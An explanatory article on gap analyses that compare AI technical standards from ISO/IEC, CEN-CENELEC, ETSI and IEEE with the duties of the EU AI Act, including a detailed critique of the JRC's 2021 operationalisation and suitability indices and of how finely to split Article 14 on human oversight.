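# Gap analyses of AI standards: comparing standards with the EU AI Act and with frontier AI risks

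## Standards, legal duties and the gaps between them

A gap analysis of AI standards compares the text of technical standards with a list of duties or risks to identify what the standards don't cover. The duties mostly come from the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The risks mostly come from research on frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose AI that could pose severe risks to public safety. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), has published several of these analyses, as have the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, university groups and AI safety organisations.

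The comparison has mattered most in Europe because EU law gives a legal advantage to companies that follow certain standards. Such a company can expect the authorities to treat its product as lawful on the points the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. On points the standard omits, the company has no such advantage, and both it and the inspector who checks it have to work out what to do from the general wording of the law.

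### What a technical standard is, and who writes AI standards

A technical standard is a document, agreed by consensus in a recognised body, that sets rules or guidelines for repeated use, for example on the pitch of a screw thread, the format of a date or the steps of an audit. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Committees of experts draft the text and national members vote on it, which takes time. The JRC brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) reports that the committees working on standards for the Act often struggled to agree on which documents to start and what each should contain.

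Most international AI standards come from SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its European counterpart is JTC 21, a joint technical committee of CEN, the European body for general standards, and CENELEC, the European body for electrotechnical standards. CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, according to the European Commission, and several EU officials attend its meetings as observers and counsellors but do not draft anything. National bodies send experts to both committees. Luxembourg's, for example, offers its members access to both through a single national commission, as ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) explains.

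EU law recognises a third European body, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose work on AI is mainly about security. Two American organisations also appear often in gap analyses. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that publishes its own standards, some on the ethics of automated systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance, not a standard in the strict sense, but companies and researchers use it much like one.

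These bodies reuse one another's work. Under an agreement between CEN and ISO, CEN can adopt an international standard whole or refer to parts of it, which is far quicker than writing a new one. Much of the early gap analysis in Europe aimed to find out how much of the existing ISO and IEC work would meet the needs of the AI Act, and how much JTC 21 would have to write itself.

### Requirements and guidance

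Standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for guidance. If a standard says "The provider shall test the system before release", a company that skips the test cannot claim to follow the standard. "The provider should consider testing the system before release" is a recommendation that a company can ignore and still conform. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) notes that EN 18286, the European standard on quality management for AI providers, contains both requirements and guidance. JTC 21 is also drafting a technical report to help companies navigate the AI Act standards. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes this report as purely informative, with no requirements or guidance.

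According to the JRC brief, documents made up only of guidance and recommendations cannot support a legal presumption. An analyst may find three pages on bias in a standard and record the topic as covered. If every sentence on those pages uses "should", however, the standard requires nothing on bias and the legal gap remains. But adding requirements does not help if they are too vague to check. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* warns that a large number of abstract or open-ended requirements would be "highly counterproductive", since neither a provider nor an auditor could tell when they had been met.

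### How the AI Act works with standards

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices and leaves most systems alone. High-risk systems, which can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights, fall in between. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts CVs for recruiters, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery.

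Providers of high-risk systems must meet what EU product law calls essential requirements, set out for AI mainly in Articles 8 to 15. These are deliberately general. Article 15, for instance, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but the Act gives no figure for a CV sorter or a surgical robot. Legislators left the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

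The process begins with a standardisation request, a formal order listing the standards the Commission wants. The Commission sent the first request for AI to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the Act was final, with a deadline of April 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) is the version in force. It updated the request to match the adopted Act and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. The request lapses on 28 February 2027 unless the Commission extends or replaces it.

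The order covers ten areas, each tied to an article of the Act. One area may need several standards.

| Area requested | Article | What the article is about |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Finding and reducing risks throughout the system's life |
| Data governance and quality | 10 | Training, validation and testing data, including bias |
| Record keeping | 12 | Automatic logs of events |
| Transparency | 13 | Information for the organisations that use the system |
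| Human oversight | 14 | People's ability to monitor and override the system |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | Declared measures and levels of performance |
| Robustness | 15(4) | Resilience to errors and faults |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | Protection against attack |
| Quality management | 17 | The provider's own procedures, including monitoring after sale |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Checking the system against the Act |

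The table has no separate row for Article 11, on technical documentation, because the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to cover it in the other standards, especially the one on quality management.

For eight of the ten areas in its order, the European Commission demanded specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of the article concerned, so a standard that covers only part of the article leaves a gap. The other two areas are accuracy and conformity assessment. Standards on accuracy must make providers choose, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics. "Accuracy" here means how well a system performs the task it was designed for, and statistical accuracy is only one possible measure of that. Standards on conformity assessment must cover both providers' checks of their own systems and checks by an outside body. The Commission also lets a European standard build on an ISO or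 IEC text only if that text is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions (the contested definition is that of risk).

Every harmonised standard must include a short gap analysis, called Annex Z. In it, the drafters match the standard's clauses to the legal requirements and list any relevant requirement, or part of one, that the standard does not cover. If a clause only refers the reader to a second standard, the drafters may not claim that it covers the duties dealt with there. Annex Z is a self-assessment, though, and an outside analyst may conclude that the clauses cover less than the drafters claim.

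When a standard is finished, the European Commission reviews its substance against the Act. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. This citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. The Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, who must show that the system breaks the law. A standard that CEN and CENELEC have published but the Commission has not cited does not create this presumption, even if it is technically sound.

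EN 18286 is the only requested standard the Commission has cited so far. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other requested standards were still in development that month. For now, a provider can claim the presumption of conformity for the quality management duties that EN 18286 covers, but must show by other means that it complies on matters such as data quality and human oversight.

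A single missing topic in the AI standards could require some manufacturers to have a whole product assessed by an outside body. Several EU product laws let a manufacturer certify its own product if it has applied harmonised standards for all the relevant requirements. When such a product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if harmonised standards or common specifications also cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Common specifications are rules the Commission can adopt itself when standards are lacking.

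### General-purpose models fall outside the request

The AI Act also places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. These duties are in a separate chapter that has applied since August 2025, and they concern the model itself rather than a particular use of it. None of the ten areas above was written for these duties. The Commission's request covers only high-risk systems, and as of October 2026 the Commission had issued no request for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the service keeps up to date.

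Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, general-purpose models that follow harmonised standards cited in the EU's Official Journal are presumed to conform with the requirements those standards cover, but no such standards exist for these models. The Commission instead points providers to its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it has endorsed as a practical way to comply. Providers can use the code much as they would a harmonised standard, but following it does not give them the presumption of conformity.

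The distinction between model and system is harder to draw in practice than in law. If a company builds a CV sorter on top of a large language model, the sorter is a high-risk system, and the JRC brief says the requested standards should work for it too. But those standards will address the sorter in its intended use, not whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its developer's control. Analysts who study such severe risks have no list of requested standards to check against, so they use other benchmarks, often the policies that frontier AI companies have written for themselves.

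### When the high-risk duties apply

The delay in the standards has already moved the law. In July 2026 the EU's legislators amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They named late standards as one of the reasons, alongside the slow appointment of national authorities. The duties for high-risk systems now begin on two dates:

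- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, and gap analyses written before the amendment count down to those.

The amendment gave standards bodies more time but also more work. The Commission must now request further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I together. It must also specify, by 2 August 2027, where an existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that the product law can replace parts of the Act for the systems concerned. Standards for those systems may then have to cover fewer duties, in which case a mapping against the full list of duties would show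 gaps that no longer matter in law.

### The main published analyses

- **2021:** the JRC, on international standards and the Commission's proposal for the AI Act.
- **2023:** the JRC, on IEEE standards and the proposed Act.
- **2023:** ENISA, on standards for the cybersecurity of AI.
- **2023:** the JRC, on the preliminary work plan for European AI standards.
- **2023:** the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, on extending NIST and ISO guidance to general-purpose models.
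- **2024:** the JRC, in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, on what the ten requested areas need.

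## Choosing the legal text, the standards and the unit of comparison

Before comparing anything, an analyst has to choose a version of the law, a set of standards and how large the passages they compare should be. A poor choice can make a gap appear where there is none, or hide a real one.

### Which version of the law

In 2021 the AI Act was still a bill, the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021). Nativi and De Nigris (2021) mapped standards to it for the JRC that same year in *AI Standardisation Landscape*. They did not expect the law before 2023, and ISO estimates that a standard takes about three years from first proposal to publication. Waiting for the final Act to identify the gaps would have left standards bodies little time to fill them. The risk of using a bill is that legislators may later rewrite the provision behind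 a reported gap.

That happened to one of the three clear gaps the JRC found in 2021. It concerned data governance for high-risk systems that involve no model training, such as a benefits checker built from hand-written rules. The provision has changed twice since:

- **2021 proposal.** In the summary by Nativi and De Nigris, providers of such systems needed data management and data governance practices. None of the 22 documents they read in full mentioned these systems, so they reported a gap.
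- **2024 Act.** Article 10(6) limited the duty. For systems without model training, the Act's data rules apply only to the data sets used for testing.
- **2026 amendment.** The limit to testing data stayed, but Article 10(6) now also refers to a new Article 4a, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The change belongs to a wider extension of the rules on using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes. Those rules had previously covered only providers of high-risk systems.

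The 2024 version is easier to cover, because a general standard on the quality of testing data could do so without mentioning rule-based systems, provided its scope does not exclude them. Anyone who relied on the 2021 gap would be asking JTC 21 to write more than the law requires.

Legislators can also widen a duty. Another of the 2021 gaps was that no standard dealt with children's access to an AI system. Article 9(9) of the Act now requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 "and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups". A standard that covered only children's access would have closed the gap as the JRC worded it, but would leave much of today's duty uncovered.

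Using the final law avoids most of this, but not all. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) derived 40 sources of AI risk from Articles 9 to 15 of the adopted Act as it stood in May 2026, two months before the amendment. Three come from Article 10(5), the paragraph on sensitive data that the amendment built on. An analyst repeating the exercise today would also have to read Article 4a. The Commission's online edition of the Act labels the passages the amendment added or changed, so an analyst can see which rows of an old mapping to check again.

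A third option is to compare standards with the standardisation request. The request also has different versions for different texts of the law. The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022), for example, supported the proposed Act. The request is useful for comparison because it contains requirements that the articles do not mention. The European Commission wants standards to include, where applicable, methods for verification and testing and "objectively verifiable criteria". A standard could discuss every topic in an article and still lack these methods and criteria.

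But the request gives little detail on the duties themselves. It requires standards to cover all elements of an article without listing them, so the analyst still needs the Act. For human oversight, the general part of the request refers to sector-specific requirements in section 2.5, but that section contains only the order to cover Article 14. The request also binds only the European bodies. The experts who wrote an ISO standard in 2020 had no such order to follow, so a gap in their text does not mean they did poor work.

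### Which standards, and how much of each

Nativi and De Nigris started with nearly 140 documents on AI, which they found through earlier surveys, the roadmaps of standards bodies and conversations with experts. They cut these to about 90 by keeping those that focused on AI and its risks. They also favoured standards that apply across all sectors, and preferred standards that a company would use directly to ones that only supply vocabulary or background.

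Each filter made the work manageable but also ruled out some findings. The study left out biometrics, for example, although ISO already had many standards on the subject and some of the Act's strictest rules concern biometric identification. Preferring cross-sector standards probably also made human oversight look less well covered. Nativi and De Nigris say that oversight depends heavily on the application, so sector standards that they did not look for may contain useful text.

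They then mapped the 90 or so documents to the requirements of the proposed Act, working mainly from abstracts. They put a document in the table if any expert thought it relevant to a requirement, and they didn't try to settle disagreements. The counts below come from that first mapping. The last column is for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

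| Requirement in the proposed Act | ISO and ISO/IEC | IEEE | ETSI | ITU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and data governance | 3 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Risk management | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Technical documentation and record keeping | 5 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Transparency | 7 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Human oversight | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 4 | 10 | 14 | 8 |
| Quality management | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

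The second pass, on the full texts of 22 ISO/IEC and ETSI documents, found three ISO/IEC standards with text on every part of the human oversight requirement as the JRC had divided it. All three got the top score. From the table alone, a reader might conclude that ISO and IEC had nothing on human oversight and look to IEEE instead. One of the three standards was ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems. The abstract pass had listed it under quality management only, while the full-text pass found relevant passages for seven of the eight requirements.

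An abstract can also make a document seem more relevant than it is. An ETSI document on AI security, SAI 005, had been classed as relevant to human oversight based on its abstract, but the JRC found nothing on the subject in the full text.

Reading more pages does not explain all of the difference, because the second pass also split the law more finely and used keyword searches to guide the experts. Still, an abstract describes only a document's main subject, so a standard on managing an organisation's AI may well contain a page on oversight that its abstract doesn't mention. Abstracts are therefore good enough for deciding what to read, but they are weak evidence that a standard leaves something out.

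A table of contents reveals far more than an abstract but less than the full text. The German standards body DIN has put one online for a draft standard on human oversight. It lists clauses on reaction times, on "Overload and conflict" and on cases where people cannot technically intervene in real time, but it does not show whether those clauses contain the word "shall".

Draft standards can change after they are assessed. Five of the 22 documents in the second pass were only approved work items, a stage before the committee draft, and the JRC warned that its scores would change as the texts evolved. The reason to assess drafts is that the committee can still act on the findings, whereas correcting a published standard requires a revision or a new standard. But a company that wants to know what it can rely on now can use only published standards, and for the presumption of conformity only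 those that the Commission has cited.

The choice of standards also depends on money and copyright. ISO sells its standards, and Nativi and De Nigris chose documents for the second pass partly because they could obtain the text. They left IEEE and ITU documents, which fill much of the table above, for a later edition. Because of intellectual property rules, the public report also omits the most useful part of the results, the tables that set passages from each standard beside the duties they were supposed to meet. Readers can therefore see that a standard matched a duty, but not which sentence the match was based on.

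Access to harmonised standards may improve. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that an overriding public interest justifies their disclosure. The European Commission acknowledges in its request that people may apply for access to the AI standards on that basis. The judgment concerns harmonised standards, so it does not give access to the whole ISO and IEC catalogue.

### How finely to split the law

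Article 14, on human oversight, contains many duties, so a single yes or no can't show which of them a standard covers. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, goes through the article paragraph by paragraph in its guide for companies. Nativi and De Nigris divided the 2021 version into three units: the risks that oversight should prevent, the measures that providers and users should take, and what the people overseeing the system should understand and be able to do.

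Schnitzer and colleagues split the law by rule, so that another team applying the same rules should get the same list. They began with the smallest numbered piece of text, such as Article 9(5)(a), and gave each item in a list the subject and verb of the sentence that introduces it. Where one piece contained several obligations, they divided it again, using "shall", "must" and "may" as markers. This gave 111 candidates. They then removed 24:

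- 4 from Article 8, which they judged to impose no obligation of its own;
- 7 that used "may" and so only gave permission;
- 6 addressed to the Commission, to assessment bodies or to parts of the Act itself, instead of to companies;
- 7 that merely introduced the requirements after them.

That left 87 requirements, 12 of them in Article 14. The table below shows one way to split Article 14 into 12 requirements under these rules, using the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The last column tests an invented standard against them. On oversight, that standard requires only a stop button, a way to override the system's output and a manual on the system's limits.

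| Provision | Content | Does the invented standard cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Partly |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | No |
| 14(3) | Measures fit the system's risks, autonomy and context | No |
| 14(3)(a) | Measures that the provider builds in | Yes |
| 14(3)(b) | Measures that the organisation using the system carries out | Not needed, as (a) is enough |
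| 14(4)(a) | Overseers understand the system's limits and can monitor it | Partly |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output | No |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | No |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or override it | Yes |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene or stop the system safely | Yes |
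| 14(5), first part | Two competent people confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it | No |
| 14(5), second part | Exception for some police, migration and border uses | Nothing to cover |

If the unit is the whole article, this standard would probably pass, since it plainly deals with human oversight. The three units used in 2021 would reveal little more. One of them combines understanding the system's limits, automation bias, interpreting output, overriding and stopping, and the JRC's method counted a unit as covered if the standard had any relevant passage. The stop button would therefore have been enough to cover the unit, even though the standard doesn't mention automation bias. This omission is serious because an overseer who trusts the system too much may never press the button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025)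 lists awareness of automation bias as a separate sub-requirement.

A summary can also leave out parts of the law before the comparison begins. In the JRC's breakdown of human oversight, the entry on risks lists health and safety but not fundamental rights, which Article 14(2) includes. None of the breakdown's three units covers the check by two people.

Finer units have drawbacks too. Comparing 22 standards takes 176 judgments with 8 broad requirements, 528 with the JRC's 24 sub-requirements, and 1,914 with 87 requirements. Splitting also separates provisions that belong together. Article 14(3) accepts built-in measures, measures for the user, or both, so an analyst who treats points (a) and (b) as separate duties will report a false gap when a standard covers only one. Some text imposes no separate duty but governs how to read the rest. Article 8 is on the list of deletions above, but the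 European Commission relies on it for the rule that companies must apply the requirements in light of a system's purpose and the state of the art. An analyst can split finely and note these links and rules beside each unit they affect.

The finer list does let an analyst sort duties by kind. Schnitzer and colleagues had four raters, all from the same institution, classify the 87 requirements. The raters classed 40 as duties to run a process and 20 as duties to produce documents. Only 27 directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI, including 8 of the 12 on human oversight (Article 14). All 18 requirements in Article 9, on risk management, were process duties, and some have close equivalents in general standards such as ISO 31000. An analyst might therefore look for text on the Article 9 duties in older management standards, and expect to need AI-specific standards for most of Article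 14.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) takes the splitting a step further by pairing each sub-requirement with an activity that would verify it. Trying to name such an activity is a useful test of whether a unit is small enough. If nobody can think of one, the unit is too broad or too vague.

### Mapping terms and requirements as linked data

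The smallest unit of comparison is a single word. Two texts may both require a provider to reduce "risk" but mean different things by it, and then matching their sentences is weak evidence that the requirements agree. *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements* (Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis, 2024) therefore records terms and requirements separately and links them in a knowledge graph. This is a network in which every item has its own web address and every link has a named meaning, so software can follow the links and outsiders can inspect them.

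In the first of three phases, the analyst picks out a document's defined terms, usually from the definitions section, and every clause with "shall" or "shall not". The analyst then splits each clause into one or more requirements that cannot be divided further.

In the second phase, each term and each requirement becomes an item in the graph. Links record which requirements belong to the same article, which terms a requirement uses and who has to carry it out. A requirement on senior managers, for instance, has a link called "implementedBy" to the term "top management". Terms can also be linked as broader, narrower or related. Hernandez and colleagues chose these loose relations over strict logical classes because experts still disagree about the basic concepts of trustworthy AI, and a stricter model would have required taking sides.

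The third phase is publication in a database that anyone can query. A user can look up a legal duty and see the terms it relies on and the related requirement in a standard.

The method puts terms that a law uses but never defines in a separate category. Hernandez and colleagues extracted 118 requirements and 46 defined terms from the draft AI Act, plus 23 terms that appeared in the requirements without a definition, including "human oversight", "residual risk" and "children". Anyone writing a standard has to choose a meaning for these undefined terms, so a company might follow the standard faithfully and still miss what the law meant.

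The design also allows for partial matches. A standard may address a duty but define a key term differently, or use "should" where the law uses "shall". Unlike a table of ticks, a graph can store these differences along with the link.

The team mapped less than the method allows. They took terms from ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI vocabulary, and requirements from the template that ISO uses for all its management system standards. ISO/IEC 42001 follows that template, but the team left out the AI-specific text that the committee added to it. The legal provisions they list are Articles 8 to 13, Article 15 and the provider duties in Articles 16 to 23 of the draft. Article 14 is missing, so the team could not have found the automation bias gap in the example above with their graph. Because the two studies differ in scope, the team's 118 requirements and the 87 of Schnitzer and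 colleagues are not counts of the same thing.

The evaluation was limited too. Hernandez and colleagues ran a tool that checks such graphs for 32 common design faults, and it found only minor ones, such as missing labels. This is evidence that the database is well built, but not that its links between legal duties and clauses are right, which lawyers or standards experts would need to check. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 118 requirements the template meets, so it offers a method for gap analysis more than results.

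The team planned a second version for the final Act, and even changes to single terms matter. For example, "risk" was one of the 23 undefined terms in the draft, but Article 3 of the final Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Schnitzer and colleagues now describe the graph as based on an outdated version of the law. But each requirement is a separate item with its own links, so an update should only require replacing the items that changed and rechecking their links.

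## Scoring coverage with numbers: the Commission's 2021 index

After their first pass over the abstracts, Nativi and De Nigris wanted a less subjective way to compare the 22 documents they read in full, so they gave each document two scores. The operationalisation index estimates how far the document turns the requirements of the proposed AI Act into rules that a company can follow and check. The suitability index combines that score with other traits, such as how close the document is to publication. The report contains the formulas and most of the inputs, so anyone can redo the calculations. Some of the rankings, including which standard came first, depend as much on choices in the arithmetic as on what the standards contain.

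### From legal text to matches

The work began with a rewriting of the proposed Act as eight requirements, divided into 24 sub-requirements.

| Requirement | Number of sub-requirements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data governance | 2 | Data sets for training, validation and testing; data practices for systems that are not trained |
| Technical documentation | 2 | What the documentation contains; keeping it in a single file |
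| Record keeping | 2 | Automatic, traceable logs; what the logs contain |
| Transparency | 4 | Whether instructions exist; the provider's details and the system's performance; its purpose, accuracy and risks; later changes and maintenance |
| Human oversight | 3 | Risks to prevent; measures to take; what overseers understand and can do |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 3 | Accuracy measures; resilience to errors and attacks; feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release |
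| Risk management | 6 | A continuous process; identifying risks; reducing them; conditions for operating the system; testing; children's access |
| Quality management | 2 | Written policies, procedures and instructions; 13 techniques and processes, from data management to incident reporting |

Nativi and De Nigris then listed keywords for each requirement, combining words from the law with technical terms. The list for record keeping, for example, has "record", "log", "monitor", "control", "data provenance", "input" and "database". A program searched each document for these words, took account of where in the text they appeared, and returned each hit with the surrounding text. Experts read the documents and judged whether the hits were relevant to the requirement.

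The experts were essential because words such as "control", "test" and "quality" are common in technical standards on any subject. The team identified many relevant paragraphs in ISO/IEC 24372, an overview of computational approaches to AI, but decided that none would help a company carry out the Act's requirements. They scored it zero, which they thought fitted a draft technical report, since technical reports explain a subject without setting requirements. ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety, was also a draft technical report, at an even earlier stage, but it received some of the highest scores in the study. The published method has no rule for when a relevant passage is too weak to count.

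Keywords can also miss relevant passages. The list for human oversight includes "human control", "interpret" and "arrest", but not "override" or "automation bias". If a passage used only the missing words, an expert had to spot it unaided.

### From matches to an index

The scoring starts with a yes-or-no value, written θ (theta). For a standard s and sub-requirement l of requirement k:

θ(s, k, l) = 1 if s contains any text that matches the sub-requirement, and 0 if it contains none

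The standard's score on requirement k is the share of sub-requirements that it matches. Here n is the number of sub-requirements in k:

O(s, k) = [θ(s, k, 1) + θ(s, k, 2) + … + θ(s, k, n)] / n

The total operationalisation index, O(s), is an average of the eight requirement scores that leaves out the zeros. Here c(s) is the number of requirements on which the standard scores above zero:

O(s) = [O(s, 1) + O(s, 2) + … + O(s, 8)] / c(s)

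The table below shows this calculation for three drafts: ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, ISO/IEC 38507 on how organisations should govern their use of AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management. The last row uses a different divisor for comparison.

| Requirement | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 38507 | ISO/IEC 23894 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and data governance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Technical documentation | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
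| Record keeping | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Transparency | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Human oversight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Risk management | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Quality management | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Sum** | 5.58 | 3.83 | 5.33 |
| **Requirements above zero** | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| **Sum divided by requirements above zero** | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| **Sum divided by eight** | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

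ISO/IEC 42001 ranked first of the 22. Its scores add up to 5.58, which is divided by seven because the standard had no match on record keeping. The result is 0.797, which the report prints as 0.79. This score is for an early draft, as the standard was then in the third of ISO's seven stages, two stages before the enquiry.

Nativi and De Nigris rated each document's score on a requirement as very high (0.7 or more), high (0.5 to 0.7), medium (0.3 to 0.5) or low (0.1 to 0.3). They found three of the 22 documents irrelevant to every requirement: ISO/IEC 24372, ETSI's classification of AI threats and ETSI's statement of the security problem. They counted 14 documents that scored high or very high on at least one requirement, but their table of scores shows 17. Only ISO/IEC documents scored very high on any requirement. ETSI's documents scored well only on data governance and on accuracy, robustness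 and cybersecurity, as expected from a group that works on securing AI.

The labels make thin evidence look strong when a requirement has few sub-requirements. With two sub-requirements, the only possible scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, so a single match is enough for "high". Risk management has six, so a single match scores 0.17 and is labelled "low". The report lists 14 documents as high on data governance, more than for any other requirement. Each scored 0.5 for having some relevant text on training, validation or testing data.

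The table that maps documents to sub-requirements covers only 23 of the 24. It leaves out feedback loops, where a system keeps learning from data that its own outputs have influenced. This is one of three sub-requirements under accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the scores for that requirement are consistent with dividing by two instead of three. ISO/IEC 42001 got a full 1 for matching the other two. Its score sheet shows no match on feedback loops, so counting all three would lower that score to 0.67 and its total index to 0.75. ISO/IEC 38507, at 0.77, would then rank first.

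Some printed scores don't follow from the formulas. For ISO/IEC 24668, on managing big data analytics, the score sheet lists matches for both sub-requirements on record keeping and all four on transparency. That should give 1 on each, but the printed scores are 0.25 and 0.12. The listed matches would raise the standard's total index from 0.30 to about 0.76, almost level with ISO/IEC 38507. The experts may have thought the passages too thin for full marks. That would be sensible, but the formula accepts only 0 or 1, not partial marks.

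The scorers also marked thin passages down inconsistently. On quality management, the sheets for ISO/IEC 20547-3 (big data architecture) and ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (robustness of neural networks) list the same three items, but the first document got 0.25 and the second 0.5. The report also prints an average of 0.58 for ISO/IEC TS 4213 (measuring how well machine learning classifies), although its scores sum to 2.41 over five requirements, which makes 0.48. The higher figure moves the document from the low group to the medium one.

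### Why the divisor changes the ranking

In the comparison above, ISO/IEC 23894 scores at least as well as ISO/IEC 38507 on every requirement, and better on technical documentation, on record keeping, and on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its index is still lower, because its 5.33 points are averaged over eight requirements, while the 3.83 points of ISO/IEC 38507 are averaged over five. Dividing both sums by eight reverses the order, giving 0.67 for ISO/IEC 23894 and 0.48 for ISO/IEC 38507.

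Under the published rule, a committee could lower its standard's score by adding useful text. If ISO/IEC 38507 had included a clause on automatic logs that matched one of the two sub-requirements on record keeping, the sum would have risen to 4.33 and the divisor to six, so the index would have dropped from 0.77 to 0.72.

Nativi and De Nigris left out the zeros because they didn't expect any single standard to cover the whole Act and didn't want to penalise specialised ones. ETSI's document on security testing matched one sub-requirement, on resilience. Its index is 0.5 under their rule but would be 0.06 with a divisor of eight, even though a company that needs to test its system's security may not care that the document omits record keeping.

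Averaging only the nonzero scores estimates how thoroughly a standard covers the requirements it touches, while dividing the total by eight estimates how much of the Act it covers. The second average is closer to what people usually mean by coverage, and it is better for choosing a single standard as a base for broad compliance work. For a specialised standard, the score on the relevant requirement is more informative than either average.

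Even dividing by eight involves a judgement about what matters, because it gives every requirement the same weight regardless of how many sub-requirements it has. A match in quality management is therefore worth three times as much as a match in risk management. If every sub-requirement counts equally instead, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 tie with 17 matches each on the score sheets, and ISO/IEC 38507 has 14. The law doesn't rank its requirements in this way, and a company has to meet all that apply to it.

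### Adding maturity and other traits

A standard can match many requirements and still be of little use, for instance if it is years from publication or applies only to one industry. Nativi and De Nigris therefore combined the operationalisation index with four other traits in a suitability index, S(s):

S(s) = [w₁ × O(s) + w₂ × G + w₃ × C + w₄ × T + w₅ × M] / m

- G is generality, which is greatest for a standard that applies across sectors and AI techniques.
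- C is compliance management, the extent to which there are procedures for checking that a product follows the standard.
- T is the type of document, ranked from harmonised standards at the top to technical reports at the bottom.
- M is maturity, the stage the document has reached on the way to publication.
- w₁ to w₅ are weights, and m is a factor that rescales the result.

If O(s) is zero, the suitability index is also zero, however mature the standard is. The report does not give a value for m. If m is the same for every standard, it can't change the ranking, but it affects which standards reach the 0.5 threshold for high suitability.

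The index has two sets of weights, one for people who put the Act into practice and one for AI developers. The first set favours O(s) because the law was years away, so those readers could wait for drafts to mature. AI developers wanted standards they could already use.

| Trait | Weight for people implementing the Act | Weight for AI developers, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalisation index, O(s) | 1 | 1 |
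| Generality, G | 0.175 | 2.8 |
| Compliance management, C | 0.125 | 2 |
| Type, T | 0.25 | 4 |
| Maturity, M | 0.075 | 1.2 |

The developers' weights are probably wrong. The formula allows only weights from 0 to 1, and according to the text, the four extra traits count four times as much for developers, but the printed weights are 16 times those in the first column. Multiplying the first column by four would give 0.7, 0.5, 1 and 0.3, which fits both the formula and the text.

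The difference can determine which standard scores higher. In an invented example, a draft standard has an operationalisation index of 0.8 and a maturity of 0.4, a published standard has 0.6 and 1, and the two are otherwise alike. The comparison below includes only the terms that differ, before dividing by m.

| Weights | Draft | Published standard |
|---|---|---|
| For people implementing the Act | 0.83 | 0.68 |
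| For developers, as printed | 1.28 | 1.80 |
| For developers, as probably intended | 0.92 | 0.90 |

With the weights that were probably intended, the index would point the developer to the draft. Maturity has the smallest weight of the four added traits in all three versions, which is odd for an index meant to help people who need a finished document.

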